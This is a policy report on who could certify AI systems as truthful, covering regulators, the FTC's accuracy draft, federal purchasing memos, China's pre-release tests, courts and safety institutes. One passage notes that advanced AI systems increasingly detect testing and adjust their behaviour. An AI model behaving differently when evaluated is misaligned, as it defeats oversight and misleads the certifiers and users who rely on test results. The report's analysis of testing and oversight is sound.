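# Who should run AI truthfulness certification: a comparison of candidate institutions

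## What a certifier of truthful AI does and what it needs

A truthfulness certificate is a statement by an outside body that an AI system met a specified standard for avoiding false claims. Most such systems are language models, programs that answer questions and write text on almost any subject. Their users often lack the time or knowledge to check an answer, so they depend on someone else's inspection, as lift passengers do. A certificate would let a hospital, a school or an ordinary user choose a system whose truthfulness had been tested by someone other than its maker.

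*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposed a standard for what AI systems say, and institutions to test systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. It did not settle who should run those institutions. The candidates include regulatory agencies, the AI safety institutes that several governments set up to test advanced models, industry consortia, independent nonprofits, groups of universities, bodies where companies and civil society share the votes, and government-licensed private firms. As of December 2026, nobody appears to certify AI systems for general truthfulness, so the evidence on these candidates comes mostly from AI safety testing, fact-checking and older inspection trades, and only partly applies to truthfulness.

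### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

Evans and colleagues distinguish between "honest" and "truthful", which mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. They call a system honest if it says what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. A model that repeats a wrong date it learned from its training text is honest but not truthful.

Honesty is awkward to test because it depends on what a model assesses to be true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that researchers can sometimes work this out from the model's internals. They can then tell dishonesty (stating what the model assesses as false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood that the model assesses as true). When they can't work out what the model assesses to be true, honesty becomes "operationally undefined". A certifier of truthfulness avoids this problem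 because it only compares the model's statements with the world.

Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Every system would fail a standard that allowed no false statements, as would every encyclopedia. Under the negligence standard, a model fails if it cites a clinical trial that never took place, but not if it cites one that investigators later expose as a fraud, because no system could have known about the fraud. Since models are judged against the AI systems of their time, an error that was excusable in a 2021 model may count as negligent in a 2026 one, so somebody has to keep rewriting the standard.

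### Before release and after

The proposal has two roles. The certifier tests a system before deployment and grants, refuses or withdraws its certificate. The adjudicator judges individual statements that are challenged once the system is in use. One body could do both, but the work is different. If a certified system gives a million answers a day and 1% are negligent falsehoods, that makes 10,000 a day, and no test before release could list them all. The certifier can estimate the rate, but the adjudicator has to judge the individual answer, such as one that gave a patient the wrong dose.

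Evans and colleagues name four things that certification requires, one of which is full access to the system before deployment. Outside evaluators in AI safety seldom get this. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite reports that developers have restricted what evaluators may see of a model and set them very short deadlines. An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show would, in a phrase they quote, be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that developers gain nothing by withholding it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, warn that advanced systems increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.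 Good test results may therefore not predict the answers that ordinary users get, so a certifier would also want logs of real use.

Certification also requires that procurement rules, courts, insurers or app stores treat certified systems differently from the rest. Otherwise developers have no reason to apply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain this with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims equally, so a careful firm never recovers what it spent on care. Under Connecticut's 2026 pilot for AI verifiers, for example, Kalkar and colleagues note that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

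A certifier also needs proof that the deployed system is the one it tested, because a developer can change a model's weights, hidden instructions or search tool overnight. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version in one setting and reopen it when the version changes. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) outlines a technical way to provide the proof by running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can sign a record of exactly what it ran. A user could later check that the model answering them matches the one in the signed record. This would confirm only that the model is the same, and it may still give different answers with a different search tool attached.

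The remaining requirement is the ability to assess truthfulness at all.

### Why truth is harder to certify than a boiler

A boiler inspector fills the boiler with water, raises the pressure above the working limit and looks for leaks. A boiler has a single function, and every inspector reads the same number off the gauge.

Language models answer questions on subjects as varied as tax law, football results and drug interactions, so a certifier needs people who can judge answers in all of them. It also needs enough test statements in each field. Even a test of 5,000 statements has only 100 per field if they are spread evenly over 50 fields. A system that gets all 100 right in tax law could still have a true error rate there as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so the test would be a poor guarantee for someone filing a return.

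Experts also dispute some answers. Evans and colleagues suggest that when evaluators cannot settle a claim, they should penalise overconfidence but let a system express as much doubt as it likes. People can also disagree about what a statement means. A reader who joined the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI* complained that fact-checkers had read one politician's claim strictly, so that a few exceptions made it false, and another's loosely. The reader argued more broadly that fact-checkers have enormous discretion in choosing statements, experts and standards of evidence. This is one person's complaint and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs, but a truthfulness certifier would have to make the same three choices.

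A fixed answer key removes some of the discretion, but it can miss misleading answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is agreement with a predetermined dataset, from truth, which depends on context. A model can combine accurate statements in a way that misleads and still get full marks for each statement.

Joe Collman argues in *Truthfulness, standards and credibility* (2022) that a certifier cannot consult the truth directly and must rely on judges. Whatever the standard is called, it therefore enforces only that statements look credible to those judges. Developers will train their systems to pass, and the most efficient way to do that is to satisfy the judges, so the scheme rewards error wherever the judges are wrong. The worst cases are false beliefs that nearly everyone holds and wants to hold. A system that must stay consistent while protecting one such belief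 will need to give further false answers to support it. Collman would rather call systems that meet the standard "credible", a label less likely to invite misplaced trust.

The second half of the objection is that certification can move the harm elsewhere. If a certificate rules out explicit falsehoods, a system with some incentive to mislead can still do so with true statements, fiction or silence, and users who trust the certificate will be less wary. Even the rule about doubt can backfire, because when a system that is visibly expert in a subject says it has no idea whether a claim is true, people take that as evidence against the claim. Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer, truthfulness amplification, which works for users who think to ask follow-up questions. For example, a system that avoids explicit falsehoods has to admit that its last answer was misleading if the user asks.

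The objection that judges can only certify what they find credible applies mainly to contested and value-laden claims. On settled questions, such as the boiling point of ethanol or the text of a statute, what competent judges find credible is almost always true, and a good deal of harmful AI error concerns such questions. The objection is a strong argument for a narrow certificate that names the fields it covers, counts disputed questions separately, and identifies the judges, but a weaker argument against having any certificate. It also makes the choice of institution matter more, since whoever appoints the judges decides in practice what counts as true.

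### Five jobs, preferably in different hands

"Certifier" suggests one office with one stamp. A working scheme contains at least five jobs.

| Job | What it involves | Risk if the tester does it too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the standard | Fixing what counts as a negligent falsehood, how to treat disputed claims and what rate passes | The bar settles where paying clients can clear it |
| Holding the questions and answers | Writing, renewing and guarding the test set and its key | More people see the key, and a leak lets developers train on it |
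| Testing | Running the system, sampling its statements, collecting expert ratings | (this is the tester's own job) |
| Deciding | Granting, refusing or withdrawing the certificate | Staff who worked with the developer for months pass judgment on their own work |
| Supervising | Checking that the certifier is competent and impartial | The certifier vouches for itself |

Kalkar and colleagues divide the work in much the same way for independent verification organizations, the private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems. They want a standards-setting body, separate institutions to validate the test methods, the evaluators, an oversight body that admits and removes evaluators, and a fund administrator so that companies don't pay evaluators directly. The oversight body would not run evaluations itself. It would re-examine a random selection of finished evaluations,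 along with high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense.

Splitting the jobs can make test results harder to interpret. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy memo on AI safety tests, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that interpreting a result can take detailed knowledge of how the test was built. A panel that decides on certificates without having seen the questions may misread a score. In a truthfulness scheme, the standard-setter and the supervisor look easy to separate from the tester, but whoever decides on certificates needs to be able to ask the testers what a score means.

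The table's last row distinguishes certification from accreditation. A certifier attests that an AI system meets stated requirements, and a higher body accredits the certifier by confirming that it is competent and impartial. Without accreditation, the public has to trust a certifier on its own word, roughly as it now has to trust AI developers.

Neither layer exists for truthfulness. Kalkar and colleagues found that there are still no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying any kind of AI evaluator. The recent American laws and bills on independent verification that single out one kind of risk mostly focus on catastrophic risk rather than everyday falsehood. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reviewed ten AI governance instruments, and none combined a baseline for governance with independently verified outcomes and a signal that buyers could use. Standards bodies do offer certification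 of a company's AI management system, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the auditors who do it. But a company could hold such a certificate while its model got basic facts wrong. The AI Certification Working Group (2024) listed unready standards, weak demand and little investment among the gaps. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* reports that the group wanted joint certificates covering both the product and the management system.

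### Choosing among operators

Evans and colleagues list several forms that the institutions could take, but don't choose among them: new bodies, units inside platforms, existing standards bodies, and decentralised arrangements. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session, one of them was not yet ready to call for any regulation outright and wanted more groundwork first. In the Alignment Forum comments on *Truthful AI*, readers disagreed about the decentralised option. One suggested that people could opt in to a standard and choose among competing evaluation bodies. Another feared that this would balkanise the internet, with each camp certifying its own beliefs. Both could be right, since competition protects against a single captured evaluator but also lets people choose one that shares their views.

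Nobody has directly compared possible operators of a truthfulness scheme. The nearest comparisons concern AI safety. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four options for who should develop safety tests. A government institute working alone is independent and can use classified material, but the work is expensive and does nothing for the wider field. Joint work with contracted experts adds specialist skill but requires more coordination. Grants to third parties bring replication and experiment, with less quality control. AI companies have the most expertise and the lowest costs, but an obvious conflict of interest.

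The memo refers to nine criteria for choosing among the four but numbers only eight. Four concern the risk: the subject expertise required, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and how much the test's developer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: access to the model, cost, technical skill, and how easily an outsider can verify that the test works. The first step is to identify who can do the job, and the second is to determine which of them are fast and independent enough. For a truthfulness test, the criteria lean towards funding third parties, because writing the questions takes a lot of subject knowledge, little classified material and no access to the model's internals, and other experts can check the answer key. But the memo covers the development of tests, not who should hold the key afterwards or sign the certificate.

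*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead examined nine working inspection regimes, eight of them American, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, radio devices, securities ratings and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as the uncertainty of the risk, potential harm to outsiders, the cost of verifying a firm's claims and market concentration. Public bodies did more of the inspecting where the scores were high. Government inspectors collect and judge evidence themselves in nuclear cybersecurity, which averaged 2.66, and aviation, which averaged 2.43. Private auditors do most of the inspecting for radio devices and company accounts, which both averaged 1.43.

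Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on the assumptions. That range covers most of the distance between auditing accounts and guarding reactors, so the scores alone give little guidance. Stein and colleagues more specifically advise that public bodies run the tests that need sensitive information or access to a model's internals, and that supervised private auditors run standardised question-and-answer tests. A truthfulness test resembles the second kind, since it mostly consists of asking questions and reading answers. But the procedure for testing AI truthfulness is not yet standard, and people do not yet understand the risks well. Stein and colleagues consider auditors chosen by the company safe only where both conditions are met. Their study describes who does what in each industry but does not measure which regimes worked.

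Stein and colleagues describe auditors by their independence, resources, competence and access. With one addition, these give five tests for any would-be truthfulness certifier.

A certifier needs the expertise to judge statements in dozens of fields. It needs access to the full system before release, and again later to check that nothing has changed. Its funding must cover repeated testing and continue after an unwelcome verdict. It must also be independent of both developers, who want their systems to pass, and politicians, who may want their own version of events to count as true, a danger that Evans and colleagues point out.

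A certifier of truthful AI also needs legitimacy, meaning that people who dislike its verdicts still accept its right to give them. A boiler inspector hardly needs this, because a sceptic can look at the crack in the boiler. A body that rules on what is true about vaccines or election results needs it badly, and expertise alone will not provide it.

### What the testing would cost

No published budget for a truthfulness certifier exists, so these figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale. If a test samples 5,000 statements from one system, and three experts each spend 20 minutes rating every statement at $60 an hour, the 15,000 ratings would take 5,000 hours and cost $300,000. Testing forty systems a year, say four versions from each of ten developers, would cost $12 million. Question writing, computing, security, appeals and management would be extra.

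A larger sample gives a more precise estimate. If the true rate of negligent falsehoods is 1 percent, a certifier that samples 5,000 statements can estimate it to within about 0.3 percentage points. With 500 statements the margin is about 0.9 points, and the certifier could hardly tell a good system from one with twice the rate.

Expert error is a bigger worry than sampling error. Suppose each expert misjudges one statement in twenty, independently of the others, and the majority of three decides. The majority would get about 0.7 percent of statements wrong. In a sample of 5,000 statements with 50 real negligent falsehoods, the panel would also condemn about 36 sound statements, so a system with a true rate of 1 percent would score 1.7 percent. More raters per statement would reduce that error but wouldn't correct mistakes that the experts share, which is Collman's objection.

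The budget is modest for an AI developer but very large for a university group. Staffing may be the tighter limit. Rating forty systems takes 200,000 hours a year, or roughly 120 people working full time. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body directly auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of staff, a figure they call a rough first approximation. Across 50 fields, 120 full-time posts is only two or three per field. Most raters would probably be part-time specialists with main jobs in hospitals, law firms, universities or the AI industry, and the certifier would have to manage any loyalties that came with those jobs.

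## Regulatory agencies

A regulatory agency is a government body that makes and enforces rules under a statute. It can demand access that developers seldom give outside evaluators, and it can keep an uncertified system off the market or fine the company that sells one. It also answers to an elected government, which voters can remove if they dislike the agency's decisions. Private certifiers have neither these powers nor this accountability unless a government provides them.

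AI safety campaigners have recently argued for using these powers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a letter to US Senate leaders calling for binding government standards for advanced AI and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much outsiders can see. The groups were worried about catastrophic risk, but their argument about access also applies to truthfulness certification, since a developer can turn away a truthfulness tester just as easily. Their argument for government standards applies less well, because a truthfulness standard needs an answer key, and a government that wrote the key would have a say in what counts as true.

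Expert agencies also face what Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls the "capability-accountability trap". To govern a complicated technology, an agency needs specialists, but the more specialised its work becomes, the less courts, legislators and the public can check it. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." People may accept that kind of deference on smokestack emissions, but they are much less likely to accept it on claims about an election.

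An agency could run certification through consumer-protection law, through government purchasing, or by requiring approval before release. Governments have tried something close to each.

### Consumer-protection law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". To prove deception, it must show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decisions. Before 2026, its AI work largely concerned companies' claims about what their products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*. One company, for example, had misleadingly claimed that its conversational tool could replace human customer service staff.

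False advertising law would already give a truthfulness certificate some force. Suppose a developer advertises that an outside body found fewer than 1 percent of its system's statements negligently false, when the system failed the test. The FTC could pursue that as false advertising without deciding whether any of the statements were true. It can also pursue careless certifiers. In 2014 it settled with TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, after alleging that the company had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual re-checks.

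The FTC proposed going much further in July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to approve a draft policy statement (FTC, 2026). It took comments until 31 July. An executive order of December 2025 had given the agency 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Tech Policy Press, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's theory is that AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company that steers its system towards some other goal without disclosing it may be deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it regards as historical injustices.

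The theory is about whether developers are candid, so it leaves out most of what a truthfulness certifier would look for. On the FTC's reading, hallucinations (falsehoods that a language model states confidently without anyone intending it to) do not breach Section 5, though a company may breach it by misstating how often they happen. A model that invents a clinical trial has clearly produced a negligent falsehood, but its developer would not be liable for that alone. A developer that tuned its model's answers on immigration without disclosing it might face an inquiry even if every sentence were accurate. A company can escape liability by disclosing its model's aims prominently and persistently, but a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

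Critics raised several objections to the draft. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objected that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), another law firm's commentary, found that the customer service case was the only real example and the rest were hypothetical. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argued that the FTC had misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" can mean for them. Arnold & Porter expect companies to complain that the draft doesn't clearly define accuracy, truthfulness or objectivity, and that a generative system may answer the same prompt differently each time.

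Critics have also disputed the FTC's claim about state law, which was the reason for the exercise. The FTC's main target is Colorado's AI Act, which it believes could push companies to alter outputs to avoid discriminatory results. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) replied that obeying a consumer-protection law is not deception. The International Center for Law & Economics said it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible for a company to also obey the FTC Act.

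The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August 2026. Even a final version would have little legal force, since a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can issue. It would also contain no test or passing score. Deception law looks useful for punishing false claims about a certificate but poorly suited to deciding who should receive one.

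### Purchasing rules

A government can also refuse to buy systems that fail its standard. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is probably the nearest thing in US federal policy to a truthfulness standard. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas.

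The first principle would fit easily into the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed, but how agencies check it is a separate question. Their instructions are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal purchasing. The memo, known as M-26-04, requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles.

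Before buying, an agency must collect at least four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, system or data, which often includes benchmark scores
- guidance for users
- a channel for complaints about outputs, for which an ordinary inbox will do

An agency that wants more assurance may ask what the developer did in training to make answers factual, which hidden instructions govern contested questions, and how the model's honesty or accuracy scores on ambiguous questions compare with its scores on straightforward ones. It may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any government other than the federal government. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring sensitive technical data such as model weights.

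No step requires anyone outside the vendor to question the model and grade its answers. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need only amend "to the extent practicable". An agency that buys through a reseller may get even less information, because the reseller knows only what the developer chooses to share. Each agency also decides for itself whether a model complies, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

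Agencies do have a real sanction, though, because they should make compliance with the principles material to payment, which lets them terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. The government is also a large customer. Federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, by Caputo's count. If OMB told agencies to accept an outside certificate in place of the vendor's paperwork, a certifier would have the demand it needs almost at once. The memo does not govern work on AI metrics and standards for general use, which leaves room for a separate body to build the test. But the memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, so a developer might reasonably hesitate to build its testing around it.

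### Approval before release

China appears to be the only large country that requires AI services to pass a test of their answers before public release. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The test method comes from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and takes broadly the same approach.

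Under TC260-003, the provider, or a firm it hires, writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. It puts a random sample of at least 1,000 to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. To test refusals, the provider also writes at least 500 questions that the model should decline and at least 500 sensitive-sounding ones that it should answer, and samples at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second. The provider files the results with the regulator, which can run its own checks.

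Most of the 31 risks have little to do with truth. An answer fails if it incites subversion of state power, damages the national image, discriminates, reveals trade secrets or invades someone's privacy. An accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would very probably fail. "False and harmful information" is one item in the political group. Inaccuracy is a risk in its own right only for sensitive uses such as medical information, where an answer fails if it seriously contradicts scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. The question bank needs only 20 questions on that risk. If a provider wrote the minimum, about 10 of them would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that got them all wrong would lose about one percentage point.

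China's regulator had registered more than 300 AI services by spring 2025, which shows that a state can test answers on this scale. Its cap on refusals is worth copying, because without one a system could pass a truthfulness test by declining every hard question. But the regulator uses one pass mark for both political obedience and factual accuracy, so an outsider who sees only the approval cannot tell which of them it reflects.

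In the European Union, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, has strong powers over general-purpose models but does not approve them before release. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers. If these don't settle whether a developer has complied, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's interface or the source code. The Commission can then order changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers. None of the duties that the Office enforces sets a maximum rate of false statements. The Act's preamble lists the spread of false content among its examples of systemic risk, so the Office might be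 able to investigate a model that produced falsehoods on a very large scale, but it could not fail a model for giving wrong answers on a subject such as tax law.

The United States had no licensing statute for AI models in early December 2026. An executive order earlier in the year set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reported. Two proposals would replace this voluntary system with a compulsory one. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have circulated the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft but have not formally introduced it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two. Both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and neither would override stronger state laws.

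The MONITOR Act would require approval before companies release an advanced model, but independent verification organizations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Under a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would license and oversee private verifiers, according to *Frontier Act Section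 by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

These are safety bills, and published accounts of them don't suggest a truthfulness standard. But the evaluation process they propose would suit one, because an evaluator who already works inside the company and can stop a release has the access that truthfulness testers lack. Congress would only need to add a test. It is less clear that Congress should, because an official who could block a model as dangerous could then also block it as untruthful.

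### The fear of an official truth

The objection to any such power is that its errors might go uncorrected. *Truthful AI* points out that nobody has full knowledge of what is true, so every mechanism for judging it will make errors. Ordinary errors are tolerable if somebody can correct them, but Evans and colleagues worry about two cases in which nobody would. In the first, a political faction captures the body that judges truth and uses it for propaganda or censorship. In the second, nobody captures the body, but its rulings harden into doctrine, and AI systems go on repeating a view that researchers would otherwise have abandoned. Early standards may last for decades, much as constitutions do, so a bad start could be hard to undo.

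Political capture of an AI truthfulness regulator is worse than ordinary regulatory bias because it affects more people. A government that decides which answers count as correct for every certified AI system influences what hundreds of millions of people hear when they ask a factual question, and they may never see that the answers have changed. Government pressure on a single newspaper affects fewer people, and they can buy another paper. Officials can also tilt certification results without ordering anyone to lie, through their choice of questions, experts and standards of evidence.

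Americans have already reacted badly to a much weaker body than a truthfulness agency. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board to coordinate its work on false claims, such as those smugglers tell migrants. The board had no power to remove or punish speech, but critics called it a "Ministry of Truth". The department suspended it after about three weeks and shut it down in August. Its defenders blamed a vague name and a clumsy announcement, and they are probably partly right. But a truthfulness agency would have real powers and a name at least as easy to attack.

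State attorneys general, most of whom are elected politicians, offer a more direct example. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism had put Donald Trump last. He demanded internal records and warned that the answers might break state consumer-protection law. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so the kind of truthfulness standard that Evans and colleagues propose would not cover it, but Bailey treated it as a factual error. A statute on AI truthfulness would have given his demands a stronger legal basis.

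The federal purchasing rules carry a milder form of the same risk. Their truth-seeking principle is unobjectionable as written, but it is part of an order whose title names one political camp as the problem, and political appointees head the departments that apply it. A later president could keep the principle, retitle the order and use it against the other camp.

*Truthful AI* recommends that the rules aim to prevent egregious untruths rather than enforce agreement, that AI systems remain free to propose unorthodox theories if they do so truthfully, and that past rulings not strongly bind later ones. These safeguards would limit an agency that was trying to be fair, but they would do less to limit one that was not, because someone still has to decide which untruths are egregious.

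### What American courts would allow

In the United States, the First Amendment already prevents agencies from policing much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. The leading opinion warned that upholding the law would let government draw up a list of subjects on which it could punish falsehood. Fraud, defamation, perjury and a company's misleading claims about its own product remain punishable. Whether an agency can police a chatbot's answer therefore depends on whether the answer is more like a product claim, which it can police, or an encyclopedia article, which in most cases it can't.

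Fentonmiller thinks precedent favours the second reading. He cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court gave full protection to video games, which are also interactive software sold for profit, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to show as expression. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says AI models serve many purposes, only some of which count as protected speech or editing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against its maker, Character.AI. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

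The EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, put the argument against official judgments in its strongest terms in its comments on the FTC draft. It argued that a commission that decides which AI outputs are accurate enough is judging viewpoints, and doing so through "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone speaks, which American courts tolerate least. Compulsory disclaimers would make this worse. A vague rule also invites "jawboning", in which officials informally press companies to change what their products say. A company that can't tell what the rule forbids will often comply with a letter from the agency, which then never has to defend its view of the truth in court. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to answer that it targets misleading commercial statements, not editorial judgment. That answer is fairly good for a company's advertising, but it would not protect a licensing scheme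 that kept a model off the market for its answers on contested subjects.

Recent rulings on agency power matter almost as much to the choice. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress told an agency to certify "truthful" AI without defining the word, judges would decide what it meant. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies also need clear authority from Congress for policies of great public importance, so the FTC would struggle to base a national truthfulness scheme on its authority over "deceptive" practices. And since *Jarkesy* (2024), some civil penalties that agencies used to impose through their own tribunals require a jury trial. That case concerned securities fraud, and a fine for AI falsehoods might be similar enough to require a jury too. A carefully written statute could solve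 the first two problems.

For about ninety years, Congress could protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by a president who merely disagreed with them. The Supreme Court ended that on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which began when President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. No ordinary statute can restore the protection. The ruling took away the independence of the FTC, the American agency with the most obvious claim to police AI truthfulness. Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to restore accountability, because voters now know whom to blame for what an agency does. That is a respectable argument for most regulation. But a truthfulness certifier would sometimes have to grade answers about the president's own record, and the president could dismiss whoever signed the result.

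Agencies have lost expertise as well as independence. Caputo describes large staff cuts and the reclassification of career officials so that the government can dismiss them at will, which would discourage a government scientist from marking a politically convenient answer wrong. Agency procedures are also slow. Regulators took three years to change one number in the US air quality standard for fine particles, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble to do it. Under the negligence standard, requirements should become stricter as AI systems improve, but three years is longer than most models stay on the market.

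### Narrower jobs for an agency

Defenders of a public role could settle for a smaller but still useful one, in which agencies certify only narrow fields with settled answers, such as the text of statutes or approved drug doses. The relevant agency already has experts in the field and often has the answer key. But even a narrow field can become political. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page on autism to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although large studies had found no link. A medical answer key tied to that page would have changed overnight. A key drawn from several independent sources would be harder to change.

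A voluntary mark would avoid most of the constitutional problems, since the government would only be stating its opinion of a product and uncertified systems would stay legal. The US government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances works this way. But buyers could not easily check a truthfulness mark the way they can check a refrigerator's energy use with a meter, and an agency could still withhold the mark from companies whose systems gave answers the government disliked. Hospitals and schools might also come to require the mark, which would make it mandatory in practice.

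Rules that apply only to government purchasing are easier to justify, because a government must choose its own tools somehow, but their influence is harder to contain. A developer that sells one model to everyone may adjust it to satisfy its largest customer, and ordinary users would then receive the government's preferred answers without having chosen them. A separate version for government use would avoid this, at some cost to the developer.

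The most promising fallback is for the agency to supervise certifiers and never judge a claim itself. It would check that they employ competent raters, keep their questions secret, disclose their error rates and have no stake in the companies they assess. It could use its legal powers to obtain access for certifiers and punish companies that advertise certificates they don't hold. The MONITOR Act divides safety work in a similar way, with private verifiers testing and a public regulator deciding on release. For truthfulness, however, the agency would also have to leave the certification decision to others.

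This arrangement uses an agency's strengths without giving it control of the answer key. A hostile administration could still capture the process by refusing to accredit testers whose findings it disliked. But it would have to reject a named organisation openly, under published criteria, and the organisation could challenge that refusal in court far more easily than anyone could challenge a quiet change to an answer key.

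## Government AI safety institutes

A government could also leave the testing to scientists who have no power to punish developers. Most AI safety institutes work this way. Developers agree to give them access to models, often before release, and can ignore the findings. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Singapore named its own in 2024. None of the three certifies AI systems as truthful, but their staff already do much of what a certifier would have to learn.

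### CAISI in the United States

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In the second half of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Its recent test reports use the name CAISI.

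NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a mandate for CAISI that is mostly about national security. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines rival countries' systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence". Only this last task is close to truthfulness, and it applies only to foreign models, so the mandate doesn't cover an American model that invents a court case.

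CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 with overheads (an assumed figure), that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The budget is also less than the $12 million or so that expert ratings of forty systems might cost.

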